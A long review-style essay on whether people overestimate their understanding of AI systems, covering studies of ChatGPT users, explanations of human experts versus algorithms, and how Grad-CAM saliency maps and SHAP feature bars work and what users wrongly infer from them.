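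Eighty of the students then tried to explain step by step how ChatGPT produces its responses, and their ratings fell. The other 90 read a university's warning against handing in AI-generated text, and their ratings rose. The warning mentioned fraud, unreliable or invented sources, and the risk of getting caught, but did not explain how ChatGPT works. Calculated from the test statistics, the fall was about 0.44 times the standard deviation of students' individual changes, and the rise was about 0.27.

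The rise is the more surprising result, since rating something twice tends, if anything, to lower the second rating. Elsayed and Verheyen suggest that students may have felt they were supposed to understand ChatGPT better after reading about it, or that they were rating how well they understood what it does. The other group's explanations give the second suggestion some support, since about 36% of them covered only how to use ChatGPT or what it can do, such as "I ask it questions and it answers me". A message about using ChatGPT could easily raise a rating that partly reflects this kind of understanding. The scale training used a bow as its example, and students may not have learned from it what a mechanism would look like in a chatbot.

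The fall in ratings may be somewhat exaggerated. The prompt told students to consider how ChatGPT's information is "selected, verified, and worded", but at the time, ChatGPT generally had no separate step for verifying what it wrote. Some students may have lowered their ratings because they could not describe a step that did not exist. Elsayed and Verheyen also excluded anyone who wrote a non-explanation such as "I know how it works". These people seem unlikely to lower their ratings, and they could be excluded only from the group that had to explain.

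Elsayed and Verheyen expected the illusion partly because an earlier experiment had found that people lowered their ratings of how well they understood a loan-risk model, even though it came with explanations. They reasoned that people should be even more prone to the illusion with AI not designed to be understood. This assumes that explanations reduce the illusion. If explanations increase it, the illusion should be smaller for AI without them.

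### Ratings in 2025 and 2026

The ChatGPT experiment took place when chatbots were new to most people. By February 2026, about half of US adults used them, up from a third in 2024, according to a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 5,119 people. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* reports that about half had heard a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022. If fluency or familiar labels inflate ratings, people may now rate their understanding of chatbots higher than the students did. But people who have heard a lot about AI don't necessarily feel that they understand it.

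*Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), a survey in Italy, asked about perceived understanding more directly. People rated their knowledge of language technology on a five-point scale with 0 as the neutral midpoint. Chatbot users averaged 0.06, close to neutral, and non-users averaged −0.99. Part of this difference may reflect real knowledge, since about half of users had some training in such technology, compared with about a quarter of non-users. Among users, people aged 65 or over rated themselves lowest, at −0.42.

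People's knowledge of labels is also patchy. In an April 2026 survey, 34% of Americans knew that "LLM" stands for "large language model", and only 41% of daily AI users did (YouGov, 2026). Nearly half of all respondents said they weren't sure, which fits the finding that people judge their knowledge of facts fairly well. We can infer little from this about whether they would also admit to not knowing how a language model works.

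Research on AI literacy compares what people say they know with how they do on tests. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) reports that the two are often weakly correlated or uncorrelated, and *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review, also describes limited alignment. A weak correlation makes self-ratings a poor guide to who knows more, but it doesn't show that they are too high on average, because some people could be overrating themselves while just as many underrate themselves.

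### Managers rate seven technologies

Muntwiler and Eppler (2023), in *Improving decision making through visual knowledge calibration*, came closer to measuring whether ratings are too high. They had 78 managers and other experienced professionals rate their understanding of seven digital technologies, including artificial intelligence, blockchain and augmented reality. The participants then explained three of these, in writing or in a sketch, and answered a diagnostic question about each. Their average rating fell from 3.38 to 2.79 after the explanations and to 2.54 after the questions. An earlier paper, *Do managers have an Illusion of explanatory depth in digitalization?*, reported the same illusion in three experiments with 358 managers.

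The managers never had to explain AI. The averages appear to cover all seven technologies, so part of the fall could be the general loss of confidence that Meyers and colleagues found for things people had not explained. The experiment also lacked a control group that gave no explanations.

However, Muntwiler and Eppler graded the 234 explanations and compared each grade with the manager's rating. By their counts, 142 of the first ratings (61%) were too high, 69 (29%) were about right and 23 (10%) were too low. In 67 of the 142 cases, managers still overrated themselves after explaining. The grades were coarse (low, medium or high), and the explanations concerned blockchain, augmented reality and the internet of things. Still, the result suggests that the drop in ratings can understate the illusion considerably, and that a small drop for AI wouldn't prove that people had judged their understanding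 accurately.

Muntwiler and Eppler argue that digital technologies meet all four of Rozenblit and Keil's conditions. These technologies have many levels and no clear end point for an explanation, and managers, who are often generalists, rarely explain them. The argument is weaker for the remaining condition, visible parts. Muntwiler and Eppler count interfaces and displays as the visible support that people confuse with their own knowledge, but a chatbot's text box shows what the chatbot is for and none of its working parts, so an interface seems more likely to make people rate their functional understanding.

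### Judges and doctors seem easier to understand

If people greatly overestimate how well they understand algorithms, they should rate their understanding high at first and much lower after trying to explain the algorithms. Two groups of researchers found that this pattern was stronger for people's understanding of human experts than for their understanding of algorithms.

Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found that people think they understand medical decisions better when a human makes them than when an algorithm does. In one experiment, people rated how well they understood the way a dermatologist or an algorithm examines skin scans for cancer, explained the process, and then rated their understanding again. Ratings fell significantly for the dermatologist but not for the algorithm, according to Boston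 University's *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services* (2020), which summarises the working paper.

Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, found a similar difference for judges, recruiters and radiologists. Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms*, reports that in Bonezzi and colleagues' first experiments, explaining lowered people's ratings of their understanding of both humans and algorithms, but more so for humans. In separate experiments, people demanded more transparency from algorithms than from human experts making the same decisions, which suggests they didn't think they already understood the algorithms.

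Bonezzi and colleagues think people project their own way of making a decision onto other humans. To test this, they told some people that even ordinary people are good at judging whether a prisoner will reoffend, and told others that ordinary people are very bad at it. In another experiment, they asked some people to write about how they differ from a radiologist or from an algorithm that reads joint scans. Each experiment had 400 participants. (The drops below come from unrounded ratings.)

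| Who decides | What people read or did first | First rating | After explaining | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Read that the task is easy | 4.64 | 3.26 | 1.38 |
| Algorithm | Read that the task is easy | 3.96 | 3.23 | 0.72 |
| Judge | Read that the task is hard | 3.76 | 3.29 | 0.48 |
| Algorithm | Read that the task is hard | 3.99 | 3.08 | 0.91 |
| Radiologist | Nothing extra | 4.17 | 3.11 | 1.06 |
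| Algorithm | Nothing extra | 3.23 | 2.72 | 0.51 |
| Radiologist | Wrote about differences | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Algorithm | Wrote about differences | 3.51 | 2.86 | 0.65 |

Both changes affected first ratings for the human experts but had no detectable effect on those for algorithms, as projection predicts. They also removed the gap between human experts and algorithms, so people overrate their understanding of humans more than their understanding of algorithms only under some conditions.

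The drops for algorithms range from 0.51 to 0.91. They are smaller than the largest drops for humans but comparable to the average drop of 0.72 that Wilson and Marsh found for household devices. However, Bonezzi and colleagues told participants to write "GAP" wherever they could not explain something, and then told them they might have changed their minds. Both instructions encourage lower ratings. They applied equally to humans and algorithms, so they don't undermine the comparison between the two, but they make the size of each drop less trustworthy.

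Drops in people's ratings of their own understanding don't measure how much they knew, but the evidence suggests that people start with a moderate illusion of understanding algorithms, probably less than one point on a seven-point scale. They seem to know that they can't see how an algorithm works, at least when it is a hidden program that assesses prisoners or scans.

Chatbots may be different because they write like people. If people project their own thinking onto a chatbot, writing about how they differ from it should lower their ratings, as it did for the radiologist. The students' rating of 4.17 for ChatGPT is higher than any first rating for an algorithm in the table, but the participants, the question and the training on the scale all differed, so this is only weak evidence.

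A modest starting rating also leaves room for explanations to raise it. Cadario and colleagues showed people a diagram of how doctors or algorithms diagnose skin cancer from photographs of moles, based on asymmetry, border, colour and diameter. Boston University reports that the diagram raised perceived understanding of the algorithm, and that people then became more willing to use it. The rise may have been justified, since the diagram did offer information. To find out, researchers would have to ask people to predict which moles the algorithm would flag. A model that learns from photographs may rely on different features from those on a doctor's checklist, so people could remember the diagram perfectly and still predict badly.

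### An explanation nobody has read

Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2025), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that believing they can access an explanation of an algorithm makes people feel that they understand it better, even if they don't open the explanation. This feeling can lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason.

Borrowed knowledge fits this result better than the other causes proposed for the original illusion. As in Sloman and Rabb's glowing-rock study, people learned only that they could find out how the mechanism worked.

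Ostinelli and colleagues propose instead that expecting an explanation makes people feel empowered, which makes them think they understand. They also found that the effect depends on whether people expect the explanation to help them use the algorithm more effectively. This is weak evidence for their account, because knowledge that people can look up is equally easy to borrow whether or not it is useful. But the same result could occur if people were rating their ability to use the algorithm. Researchers could separate these possibilities by promising an explanation that is easy to open but clearly wouldn't help people use the system. If ratings still rose, borrowed knowledge would be the more likely cause.

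This complicates the choice of a control group for experiments on displays. If people who see no feature bars know they could ask for them, their ratings may already be too high, and the experiment would then underestimate how much the bars inflate ratings. A better experiment would have three groups: one that never hears of an explanation, one that knows it could open one, and one that sees it. Comparing the last two would show what the display itself adds. Comparing the first two would show whether a link labelled "Why this result?" can mislead people who never click on it.

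## Saliency maps: what they show and what people take from them

The red patch over a lung on a saliency map comes from a calculation that discards most of what the model did. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced one of the most widely used methods for making these maps. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians judged explanations of medical images. Twenty of those studies used Grad-CAM.

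The method was designed for convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of pattern detectors. The last of these layers produces feature maps. Each feature map is a coarse grid of numbers, called activations, that record how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. The network turns these grids into a score for each class, such as "pneumonia". Grad-CAM then takes four steps:

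1. For each cell of each feature map, find the gradient, which is how fast the class score would rise if that cell's activation rose slightly.
2. Average the gradients over each feature map. This average is the map's weight.
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight, and add the results cell by cell.
4. Set any negative totals to zero, then enlarge the grid to the size of the image and colour it.

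Suppose a tiny network has two feature maps, each a 2×2 grid. Map 1 has an activation of 4 at the top left and a weight of 0.5. Map 2 has an activation of 2 at the bottom right and a weight of −1, so its pattern counts against pneumonia.

| Cell | From map 1 | From map 2 | Total | Value shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
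| Bottom right | 0 | −1 × 2 = −2 | −2 | 0 |

The viewer sees one red patch at the top left. The bottom right looks like the two cells where the network detected nothing, although it contained equally strong evidence against pneumonia. If this network adds up the contributions, its score for pneumonia is 2 − 2 = 0. Without the pattern at the bottom right, the score would be 2, but the saliency map would look the same.

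Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative values because they wanted to show only what supports a class, and they reasoned that regions with negative values probably belong to other classes. This works well for a photo of a cat beside a dog, but less well for a diagnosis, where the evidence against a disease can matter as much as the evidence for it.

The map also doesn't show which feature in the top left mattered. The patch in Map 1 might reflect cloudy lung tissue, the edge of a rib, or a metal marker that one hospital places on its films. If all three are in that corner, the patch would look the same whichever one mattered.

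The map also doesn't show how regions combine or what would change the output. A real network might count the cloudy tissue only when the heart looks normal, and colouring the regions can't show that rule. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that viewers can't tell whether the score would fall by 0.1 or 0.6 if a highlighted feature were missing. They add that contrast and brightness can affect the output, but a map can't highlight them because they are properties of the whole image. According to *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025), users may also misread a map because they don't know which question it answers, such as why a model chose "sports car" or why it chose some broader group of classes.

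### Maps that survive random weights

Some maps contain little information even about where the model found its evidence. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks, the numbers learned in training, with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. A network with random weights can't recognise a bird, so a map that reflects what the network learned should change a great deal.

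Grad-CAM maps did change, as did maps that simply show the gradient for each pixel. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM maps barely changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without any trained model. In maps from a third group of methods, including integrated gradients, whether a pixel counted for or against the class changed almost at once, but people could still make out the bird.

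These results seem to conflict with the original Grad-CAM paper, which reports that Guided Grad-CAM helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one. Both findings can be true if the maps depend on a network's architecture as well as its learned weights, since networks with different architectures could then produce different maps.

Later work tested more methods and questioned the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) examined layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the network to the pixels, and found that its maps still showed a bird's outline after several rounds of randomisation. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that maps from methods that leave the gradients unmodified change under randomisation, though the results depend on how one randomises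 the weights.

The most serious objection is that if a photo contains only a bird, a map that highlights the bird may be right for a trained network and look much the same for an untrained one. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backprop passed this version of the test, so its earlier failure doesn't prove that it is always uninformative. But that failure does show that people can't judge from a map's appearance whether it reflects anything the model learned.

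A map that passes the randomisation test may still not be useful. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested two networks on 25,554 chest X-rays from the United States and Vietnam. The networks' Grad-CAM maps passed the test. The researchers then measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, to see whether this could reveal when a network had wrongly reported a disease.

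At the hospital that supplied the training images, a randomly chosen correct positive result from the convolutional network had a map more concentrated on the chest than a randomly chosen wrong one about 48% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. The network's confidence was higher for the correct result about 65% of the time. The maps did better on the Vietnamese X-rays (62%), but still worse than confidence (69%). The study had no human viewers, and a radiologist might notice more in a map than its concentration on the chest. But *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, warns that a map can overlap a lesion because of the structure of the image, without showing the evidence the model used.

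### Which causes a map could trigger

A saliency map could trigger the visible-parts cause because it stays in view and seems to expose something. A radiologist interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said that heatmaps boosted his confidence "because I can see what it saw". But the parts he can see belong to the X-ray, and the network's layers and weights remain hidden. Lifting the lid of a toilet tank, by contrast, reveals some of the mechanism. Viewers of a saliency map might therefore think they know which regions the model generally relies on, when they can only read off the region highlighted in front of them. They might also think they are seeing how the model works when they are only seeing its input.

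Level confusion fits the design of saliency maps even better. A good map correctly shows where the evidence is, but it doesn't show the levels below that, which are what pattern the network detected there and how it combined that pattern with others. Someone who learns where the evidence is might assume that they also know how the network used it, much as a brain image can make a finding seem better explained.

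A saliency map contains no words, so label confusion arises only when the viewer names the highlighted region. A doctor who sees red over the lower part of a lung may think "it found the consolidation" (lung tissue filled with fluid). That name describes what the doctor recognises, but the network may have responded to something else in the same place.

The other causes seem less specific to maps. A coloured overlay is quick to read, so fluency could raise ratings. A map also looks finished because it leaves no blanks for the missing steps, which could hide the unclear end point. Users rarely have to predict a model's next output and check it, but the same is true of models that show no explanation. Borrowed knowledge doesn't require a map, since people in Ostinelli and colleagues' experiments felt they understood an algorithm better when they merely believed they could open an explanation.

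Viewers may also assume that the model recognises things the way they do. They know a cat by its ears, so when a map marks the ears in red, how the model works may seem obvious. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, studied a program that judged whether restaurant reviews were positive. When they added random noise to the program, people predicted its outputs less well but found it no less predictable. Schuff and colleagues suggest a similar cause, that people had an illusion of explanatory depth because they could judge the reviews themselves. They didn't test this idea, and the people in the noise comparison saw no explanations of the program's outputs.

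### Predicting what the model will do

Alqaraawi and colleagues ran one of the earliest tests of whether saliency maps help people predict a complex image model's outputs. They asked 64 people with technical backgrounds whether a network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photos. For each photo, everyone saw 12 similar examples with the network's outputs, and half the participants also saw saliency maps for the examples.

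People who saw maps predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who did not (*p* = .045). Both groups scored below the 71% they would have got by answering "yes" every time, since the network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photos, but they had no way of knowing how often it did. Participants mostly expected the network to be right, and did worst on the photos where it was wrong.

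The maps had a much larger effect on what people said. When asked what the network was sensitive to, people who saw maps gave answers that a map can highlight, such as legs or a tail, 84% of the time, compared with 55% in the other group. We would expect people with label confusion or level confusion to be able to name the legs without predicting much better. But the maps did not make people more confident in their predictions, so the experiment gives no evidence that the maps caused an illusion.

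The maps came from LRP, the method that in another experiment still showed the bird after much of the network had been given random weights. Some of what participants learned from the maps may therefore have been the outline of a horse.

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested four kinds of visual explanation on 950 people, with 50 in each study. These are the results for Grad-CAM maps on photos of birds:

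| Task | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether one output is correct (share judged correct) | 72% | 67% | – |
| Pick the correct answer from four options | 71% | 26% | 25% |
| Pick the model's own answer from four options | 69% | 54% | 25% |

Participants saw a map for each of the four options but not the species' names, so they had to rely on the maps. They did much better than chance at picking the model's answer, even when that answer was wrong, so the maps gave them some information about the model. But recognising an output from maps on the screen is easier than predicting the output for a new photo. The maps also hardly helped people find the correct answer when the model was wrong.

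### Better diagnoses without better understanding

Most medical studies test the doctor's diagnosis instead. This is the outcome that matters to patients, but it doesn't show how well the doctor understands the model, because a doctor can improve just by copying a good model.

The best comparisons therefore give everyone the model's output and vary only the map. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025), Sümer, Huber and colleagues asked 31 medical geneticists to diagnose 18 people from photos of their faces, before and after seeing a model's output. Accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points in the group that saw only the output and by 3.1 in the group that also saw saliency maps and scores for regions of the face, a difference that could easily be chance. When the model was wrong, accuracy fell by about 21 points with or without the maps and scores.

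Ud Din and colleagues describe a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the model's output. It was 88.5% when they also had saliency maps, a gain that was not statistically significant. In another study in the review, 45 emergency physicians used a model with Grad-CAM maps during their normal work and did not change their diagnoses.

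Some results seem more favorable to maps. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists improved from 96.7% to 99.9% when they saw Grad-CAM maps. But they read each scan without the map first, so some of the gain could come from a second look. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports 81.7% accuracy for experts with maps and 75% for those without, but the difference could be due to chance (*p* = .09).

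*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a firmer gain. Explanations raised the accuracy of 76 dermatologists by 2.8 percentage points compared with seeing only the model's output. These explanations gave detailed reasons in dermatologists' own terms, so they supplied some of what a plain saliency map leaves out.

### Trust can fall while perceived understanding rises

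Kim and colleagues found that people believed 67% of the model's wrong outputs when they saw Grad-CAM maps. The researchers call this confirmation bias. But nobody in the study judged the outputs without an explanation, so we can't tell how much of the belief came from the maps.

Doctors' reactions vary widely. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, experts reported more trust after seeing Grad-CAM maps in 86.7% of their evaluations. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), a study of a muscle disease, the radiologists complained that the highlights were too broad. Five of the seven clinicians asked fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust. Maps don't always raise trust, perhaps because a specialist can see when the highlight is in the wrong place.

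In Sümer and colleagues' study, geneticists became more confident in their diagnoses when the model was right and less confident when it was wrong. Both changes were somewhat larger with saliency maps, so the maps did not appear to make people indiscriminately confident. But the groups were small, and being confident in a diagnosis is different from being confident that one understands the model.

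Trust is also a poor stand-in for perceived understanding. Schuff and colleagues showed some people a review with its words shaded in colour and others a bar chart with the same information. People who saw the shading found the program more predictable but trusted it less. The two groups predicted its outputs about equally well. The shading seems to have raised perceived understanding without raising tested understanding, but the bar chart may instead have lowered perceived understanding. Shading on words also may not have the same effect as colours on an X-ray.

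### What people say they understand

Researchers who study perceived understanding often ask people to rate the explanation. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), for example, 65 graduate students rated whether a map gave enough information to understand the model's decision. Like the ratings of jargon and labels, these ratings don't show whether people overestimate how much they have learned.

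Users don't always rate heatmaps highly, either. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) asked 33 physicians and medical students to rate on a five-point scale how understandable several displays were. Heatmaps averaged 2.73, lower than a plain box around the finding (3.67) or no explanation (3.24). Heatmaps were also associated with the most false diagnoses, but each display came with only one correct and one incorrect output, so the heatmap cases may have been harder.

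Surgeons in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* gave saliency maps the lowest satisfaction scores of any explanation. One objected that a map shows where the model is looking but not how confident it is, a gap that level confusion would be expected to hide. Some radiologists in *Expert Perspectives* likewise wanted to know why the model had reached its conclusion. Experts may be less prone to level confusion here because they know how much more a diagnosis involves, while someone who has never read an X-ray might not notice what the map leaves out.

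Two studies come closer to measuring an illusion. In one, Kim and colleagues asked participants three times how well they understood the explanation method, on a scale where 3 meant "fair" and 4 meant "good". The average was 3.7 after a short introduction, 3.8 after the task, and 3.5 after they saw their scores. Several people said they had done worse than they expected, and nobody said they had done better.

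Ratings therefore fell by 0.2, or by 0.3 from their highest point. People who try to explain a zipper usually lower their ratings without anyone marking their work, but these participants did so only after learning their scores. Failing to read a map correctly may be harder to notice than failing to explain a zipper. However, the averages combine all four kinds of explanation, two of which were not heatmaps, and the question was about the method, not the model.

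The other study, which Ud Din and colleagues summarise, compared how well 27 ophthalmologists understood six kinds of AI output with how well they thought they understood them. They often overestimated their understanding. This is the clearest sign that clinicians overrate their understanding, but not all the outputs were saliency maps, and reading a display correctly is only part of understanding the model behind it.

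### Separating the causes

None of these studies isolates a cause of the illusion for saliency maps. The causes suggested here (visible parts, level confusion and label confusion) are inferred from what a map shows and leaves out.

An experiment could separate them by showing three groups the same X-rays and model outputs. One group would see no maps, another Grad-CAM maps, and the third equally neat patches placed at random within the lungs. Random patches are a useful control because, as Alqaraawi and colleagues mention, an earlier study found that highlighted words raised people's trust in a model even when the highlighting was random.

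Everyone would rate separately how well they knew *where* the model found its evidence and *how* it turned that evidence into a diagnosis. They would then predict its output for altered X-rays, such as one with the cloudy tissue removed. If real maps raised the "how" ratings without improving these predictions, level confusion would be a likely cause. To test the effect of visible parts, the researchers could take the maps away from half of the viewers before they rated themselves. To test for label confusion, they could print the highlighted region's name beside the map for half of the viewers and see whether the name alone raised their ratings.

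## Feature bars: what they show and what people take from them

Alqaraawi and colleagues complained that viewers of a saliency map can't tell how far the score would fall if a highlighted feature were missing. Feature bars usually don't solve this problem, even though they put a number on every input. Many bars come from an exact formula, so we can work out precisely what they leave out.

The formula comes from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among players who had contributed unequally. SHAP, a widely used software package, treats a model's inputs as the players and its output as the winnings. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, give the formula, which in slightly simpler notation is:

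φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ) × ( v(S + i) − v(S) )

- φᵢ is the Shapley value of input i, which sets the length and direction of its bar.
- n is the number of inputs.
- S is any group of the other inputs, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of inputs in it. The Σ means that one adds up the results for all such groups.
- v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have their actual values and every other input has a baseline value, which stands for its absence. v(S + i) is the output once i has its actual value too, so the last bracket is the change that i makes.
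- The first bracket is a weight. An exclamation mark means multiplying together all the whole numbers up to that one, so 3! is 6, and 0! counts as 1. If the inputs join one at a time in random order, the weight is the chance that exactly the inputs in S are already there when i joins.

The bar is therefore the average change that an input makes when it joins, taken over every possible order.

Suppose a bank's model considers only whether an applicant has a steady job (A) and a clean credit record (B). It outputs 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. The bars compare an applicant who has both with a baseline applicant who has neither. A's bar is the average change in output when A is added before B and when it is added after B. Adding A first leaves the output at 0, while adding it second raises the output from 0 to 1, so A's bar is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.5 for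 B.

Two quite different models produce the same bars. One adds 0.5 for each input, and the other outputs 1 if at least one input is present.

| | Needs both | Adds them up | Needs either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output with A only | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Output with B only | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Output with both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bar for A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bar for B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

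If the applicant loses her clean credit record, the first model's output falls to 0, the second's falls to 0.5, and the third's stays at 1. Someone who takes a bar of 0.5 to mean that losing that record would lower the output by 0.5 is right only about the second model. The formula divides the joint effect of the two inputs equally between them, and the bars don't show that there was a joint effect.

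The bars always add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output, which is 1 here. That is useful, but it could also hide the unclear end point, because an explanation whose numbers add up exactly looks finished even though it leaves out the rule that connects the inputs.

The bars also depend on the baseline, so viewers who don't know the baseline can't tell what the bars explain. Suppose the bank compares the applicant with someone who has a steady job but a poor credit record. For the model that needs both, the bars are now 0 for the job and 1 for the record, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection* (2021) reports that most of the models it examined were sensitive to the choice of baseline. An all-black image is a common baseline for pictures, but there is no obvious equivalent for a bank transaction.

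### Shapley values for loan predictions

The most direct test of the illusion with these values is the loan experiment that led Elsayed and Verheyen to expect an illusion about ChatGPT. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) asked people to imagine lending money through a website. A random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven facts, such as credit history and number of dependents.

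Participants saw a table of 16 borrowers. Each fact about a borrower was shaded red if it raised the predicted risk and blue if it lowered it, with a stronger colour for a larger effect. Pointing at a cell showed the size of the effect. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points from a baseline of 32%. Participants could also sort the table, bring up new borrowers and see the prediction for a borrower they had made up, so they had more chances to learn about the model than most people who see feature bars.

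Chromik and colleagues trained participants to use a seven-point scale. A 1 meant being able to name the facts the model used and what it predicted. A 4 meant understanding the relative importance of those facts, and a 7 meant also understanding how much each value mattered and how the facts interacted.

Forty people recruited through a university mailing list took part by video call with a moderator, and 107 others took part online on their own. Those 107 first spent about five minutes with only the predictions. Everyone then explored the shaded table, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model made its predictions, answered eight prediction questions, and saw how they had done.

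| When people rated their understanding | With a moderator (40 people) | Online (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions alone | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the shaded table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

For six of the eight questions, people chose which of five ranges the predicted risk would fall in. For the other two, they picked the borrower with the highest or lowest risk out of three. People who worked with a moderator got 2.85 right on average, and people online got 2.66. Guessing would have given 1.86, so both groups had learned a little about the model.

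#### How much of this is an illusion?

The shading raised online ratings by 0.42 points, and about half the group raised their ratings by at least one point. But no group kept studying the unshaded table for comparison, so some of the rise may come from having more time. People also weren't tested before the shading appeared. If their predictions would have been even worse without it, part of the rise was justified.

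The online group's final rating was 0.69 points below their rating *before* they saw any shading. By their own later judgement, they had overrated their understanding of the model from the start, so the shading can't have caused the whole fall. This fits the evidence that people have a moderate illusion of understanding even for algorithms that come with no explanation.

With a moderator, ratings fell by 0.65 points after people wrote an explanation, about as much as Wilson and Marsh found for household devices. Online, they fell by only 0.14, which could be due to chance. Chromik and colleagues think the online group relied on quick impressions and didn't notice the gaps in their understanding. That is plausible, since the online group spent 6.7 minutes writing on average, compared with 10.9 for the moderated group, and had explored the table for less than half as long. But people may also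 rate themselves more modestly while someone is watching. The study had no control group that wrote nothing, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from explaining.

The prediction questions did not lower ratings in either group. Someone who has to choose one of five ranges can always give an answer, and nothing happens if it is wrong. In that respect, answering the questions is like listing reasons for supporting a policy.

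The largest fall, 0.99 points online, came only after people learned their results. This could be ordinary learning, since anyone who expects to do well in an exam and then gets three of eight questions right will think less of their knowledge, whether the exam was about mechanisms or capital cities. The original illusion is more specific because people discover the gap in their knowledge just by trying to explain.

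Even if the fall in ratings reflects ordinary learning, the earlier ratings could still have been inaccurate. If people had judged themselves well on average, some would have done better than they expected and others worse, and the average rating would have barely moved. The fall suggests that most people expected to do better than they did.

They may also have rated themselves too low afterwards. Three out of eight looks like a failure to someone who doesn't know that guessing gets fewer than two right on average. Online participants tended to lower their ratings even when they got five right. A rating of 4 means only that a person thinks they know which facts matter more than others, and they could be right about that and still choose the wrong range. The scores therefore can't show that 4.63 was too high, or by how much.

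#### Two causes that nobody varied

Chromik and colleagues suggest two of Rozenblit and Keil's causes, confused recall and label confusion. In confused recall, their version of the visible-parts cause, people turn what they saw in a few cases into general rules, and don't notice that the rules fail until they have to recall them. In label confusion, someone who knows which facts the model uses, and what those facts did for some borrowers, may feel that they know how it makes all its predictions. This second cause seems closer to level confusion, because the shading gives correct information about single predictions, and the mistake is to assume that it extends to the whole model.

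Six of the participants who had a moderator thought aloud, and their comments give both suggestions some support. One rule participants made up, that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, overlooked the effect of other facts, such as gender. All six noticed that the facts interact, but they often misjudged how much. When writing their explanations, some relied partly on the colours they remembered.

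These comments show what people misunderstood about the model but not what raised their ratings, and the experiment varied neither cause. To test confused recall, the researchers could have left the table on the screen for half the participants while they wrote and re-rated themselves. To test label confusion, they could have replaced names such as "credit history" with codes such as "F3" for half the participants. The shading would have represented the same numbers in both groups, so any difference in ratings would have come from the names.

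### Professionals who take the charts at face value

Chromik and colleagues' participants mostly had little practical knowledge of AI. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied people who build AI models. They watched 11 data scientists explore a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had planted problems in the data. For example, they changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, which made high earnings look unusually common at that age.

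Five participants used SHAP charts. The other six used charts of a generalised additive model, which scores each input separately and adds the scores. On average, participants noticed only 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the spike at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Only 4 of the 11 were suspicious of the spike.

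Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. When asked what the score axis meant on a chart explaining a single prediction, 5.6% gave an accurate answer and more than half showed no understanding of it. Many thought the axis showed the model's prediction. Participants who used the additive model read their charts more accurately than those who used SHAP, and were more confident that they understood them.

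In the survey, people who read the charts more accurately were also more confident that they understood them, with a correlation of 0.49. The researchers swapped the names of the inputs on some participants' charts, so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, though few said outright that anything was wrong. They were as confident as the others that they understood the charts, which isn't necessarily a mistake, because a chart with the wrong labels is just as easy to read.

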